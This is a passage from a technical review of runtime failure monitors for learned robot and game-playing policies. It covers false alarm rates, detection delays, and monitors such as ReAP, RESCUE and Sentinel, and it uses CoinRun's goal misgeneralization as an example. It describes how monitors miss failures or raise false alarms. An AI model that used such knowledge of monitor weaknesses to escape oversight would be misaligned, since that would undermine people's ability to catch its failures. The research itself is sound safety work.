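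But those supervisors also had more information, because they had practised on the changed tasks with the expert. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap comes from a richer rule and how much from that practice. Training the same kind of network only in rehearsal would separate the two effects. The benchmark allows this test, but the team left it for later.

In 15 of the 19 tasks, the reference supervisors that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. The difference was smaller in the grid worlds, where the observation is a simple list of what is in each square. Like the CoinRun result, this suggests that a policy trained only to do its task doesn't necessarily keep the information a supervisor would need to check it.

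### False alarms in failure detectors

Instead of deciding at every step who should act, many recent supervisors only raise an alarm when a robot seems to be failing. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) sets out the usual terms. A runtime monitor turns everything the robot has observed and done so far into a score, and it raises an alarm at time T, the first moment the score exceeds a threshold. For an episode of at most H steps,

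$$\text{false alarm rate} = P(T \le H \mid \text{success}), \qquad \text{detection time} = E[\,T \mid \text{failure},\ T \le H\,]$$

The detection time counts only the failures the monitor catches. A monitor that catches 10 of 100 failures at step 20 therefore looks faster than one that catches all 100 at step 60, so researchers also need to report the share of failures caught.

Researchers have tested most of the newest monitors on robots that handle objects rather than robots that navigate. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trained monitors on a policy's internal activity. One caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, and its alarms came a median of 10 steps after the failure began. Another caught 95%, with false alarms in 6% of successful episodes and a median delay of 25 steps. Those delays may be short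 enough for a robot to pick up a cup it dropped, but a moving vehicle could already have hit something.

Even a 3% false alarm rate can be a nuisance when the robot rarely fails. Suppose it fails in 50 of 1,000 episodes. The more accurate monitor raises about 50 correct alarms and 28 or 29 false ones, so roughly one alarm in three is false. The other monitor raises about 48 correct alarms and 57 false ones.

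On two sets of tasks, the monitor that used the network's unprocessed activity tended to raise its alarm sooner, but 29% to 38% of its alarms came before the simulator registered a failure, compared with 7% to 21% for a monitor that combined several signals. These early alarms may have predicted the failure, or they may have been false alarms in episodes that later failed for another reason.

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train a monitor specifically to predict failures. It combines a detector, trained on camera images from successful and failed runs, with a second network that forecasts how a proposed action will change the detector's internal representation. The monitor can therefore estimate the risk of an action before the robot carries it out.

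An accurate alarm can still do harm if the response to it is poor. *RESCUE* (2026) compared outcomes with and without the intervention an alarm would trigger, using 1,562 episodes and 128,340 alternative continuations. The robot's ability to recover depended on which intervention was available. Some monitors that did well on the usual detection and timing measures made the overall outcome worse once the comparison included false alarms, the rarity of failures and the downsides of intervening. The restart timer for stalled cars has the same weakness, since it can make a car move when it was right to wait.

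### Giving the monitor a description of the task

Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses information that confidence and novelty don't provide. One of its two parts, STAC, checks whether the policy's successive plans agree. It raises an alarm when the plans are erratic but misses a policy that consistently does the wrong thing. To catch those failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, with no extra training, to judge from video whether the robot is making progress on its task.

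In CoinRun, STAC would probably not flag an agent that runs smoothly to the right. A vision-language model instructed that the agent should collect the coin could detect the agent jumping over it and carrying on. This would be a useful experiment because the model would get the goal from the instruction rather than from the levels in which the coin and the wall always appeared together. The model might still flag the mistake too late, since it is obvious only after the agent has passed the coin.

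The instruction also has to specify whether color or shape defines the goal, because training left this ambiguous. In the maze with a line, a model given the instruction that the agent should reach "the yellow line" would be shown a yellow gem and a red line, and the instruction wouldn't make clear which one the designer meant.
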